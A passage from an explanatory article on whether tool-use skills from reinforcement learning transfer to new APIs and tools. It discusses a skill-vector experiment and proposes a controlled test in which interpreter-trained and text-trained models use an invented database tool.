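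$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{new}}^{\text{SFT}} + \left(\theta_{\text{movies}}^{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{movies}}^{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Skills learned with one set of APIs can help with another. Across 20 other categories, the average success rate rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, and every category improved. On advertising APIs, it rose from 0% to 16.7%. In one example, a user asked to download a post from a private Instagram account, and the API returned an error. The model without the skill vector then called tools that don't exist, while the model with it handled the error properly.

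This still falls short of tool transfer. The models had studied the new APIs' documentation during fine-tuning, and all the APIs use the same call format. An API that looks up a film is also much more like one that looks up an advertisement than like a Python program. Tang and colleagues didn't start from a model trained with a code interpreter.

None of these studies clearly measures how well a model trained only with an interpreter uses a new kind of tool without further training. Experiments that train with Python and search together, such as AutoTIR's, don't test this because the model has trained with both tools. Even if a model can use a new tool described in its prompt, that ability may come from its general training rather than from its training with the interpreter.

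### How to test tool transfer

A direct test of transfer to a new tool would train two copies of the same model on the same mathematics problems, one with an interpreter and one in text only. Both would then get a tool invented for the test, such as a database with its own query language, so that neither knows it from pre-training. The prompt would explain how to use it. The test questions would require facts that exist only in the database, except for some that need no tool, which would detect unnecessary calls.

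Each copy would answer with the tool working and with it switched off but still described in the prompt. If $C$ is the accuracy of the copy trained with code and $T$ that of the copy trained in text, the transfer effect is

$$(C_{\text{on}} - C_{\text{off}}) - (T_{\text{on}} - T_{\text{off}})$$

Suppose the copy trained with code scores 48% with the new tool and 20% without it, while the other copy scores 35% and 19%. The tool adds 28 points for the first and 16 for the second, so training with an interpreter accounts for 12 points of the first copy's gain. Comparing only 48% with 35% would also count any difference in how well the two copies answer without the tool. Because training runs vary, the researchers should repeat both with at least three seeds. A third copy trained directly with the database would show how much room for improvement remained.

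The invented tool also lets researchers vary one property at a time. The standard version would return short, repeatable results with helpful error messages, and any changes it made could be undone. Other versions would return vague errors, return different results for the same call, add a page of irrelevant text or make changes permanent. Delay in the tool's responses mainly affects the cost of training, so this test can leave it out.

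Each version should accept calls both as Python code and in an unfamiliar format. The call format may matter because Hao and colleagues' collapsed model failed in one format but still worked in another. If the transfer effect appears only with Python calls, the model has mainly learned to write code blocks. If it appears in both formats but disappears when the error messages become vague, the model is probably transferring a debugging skill.
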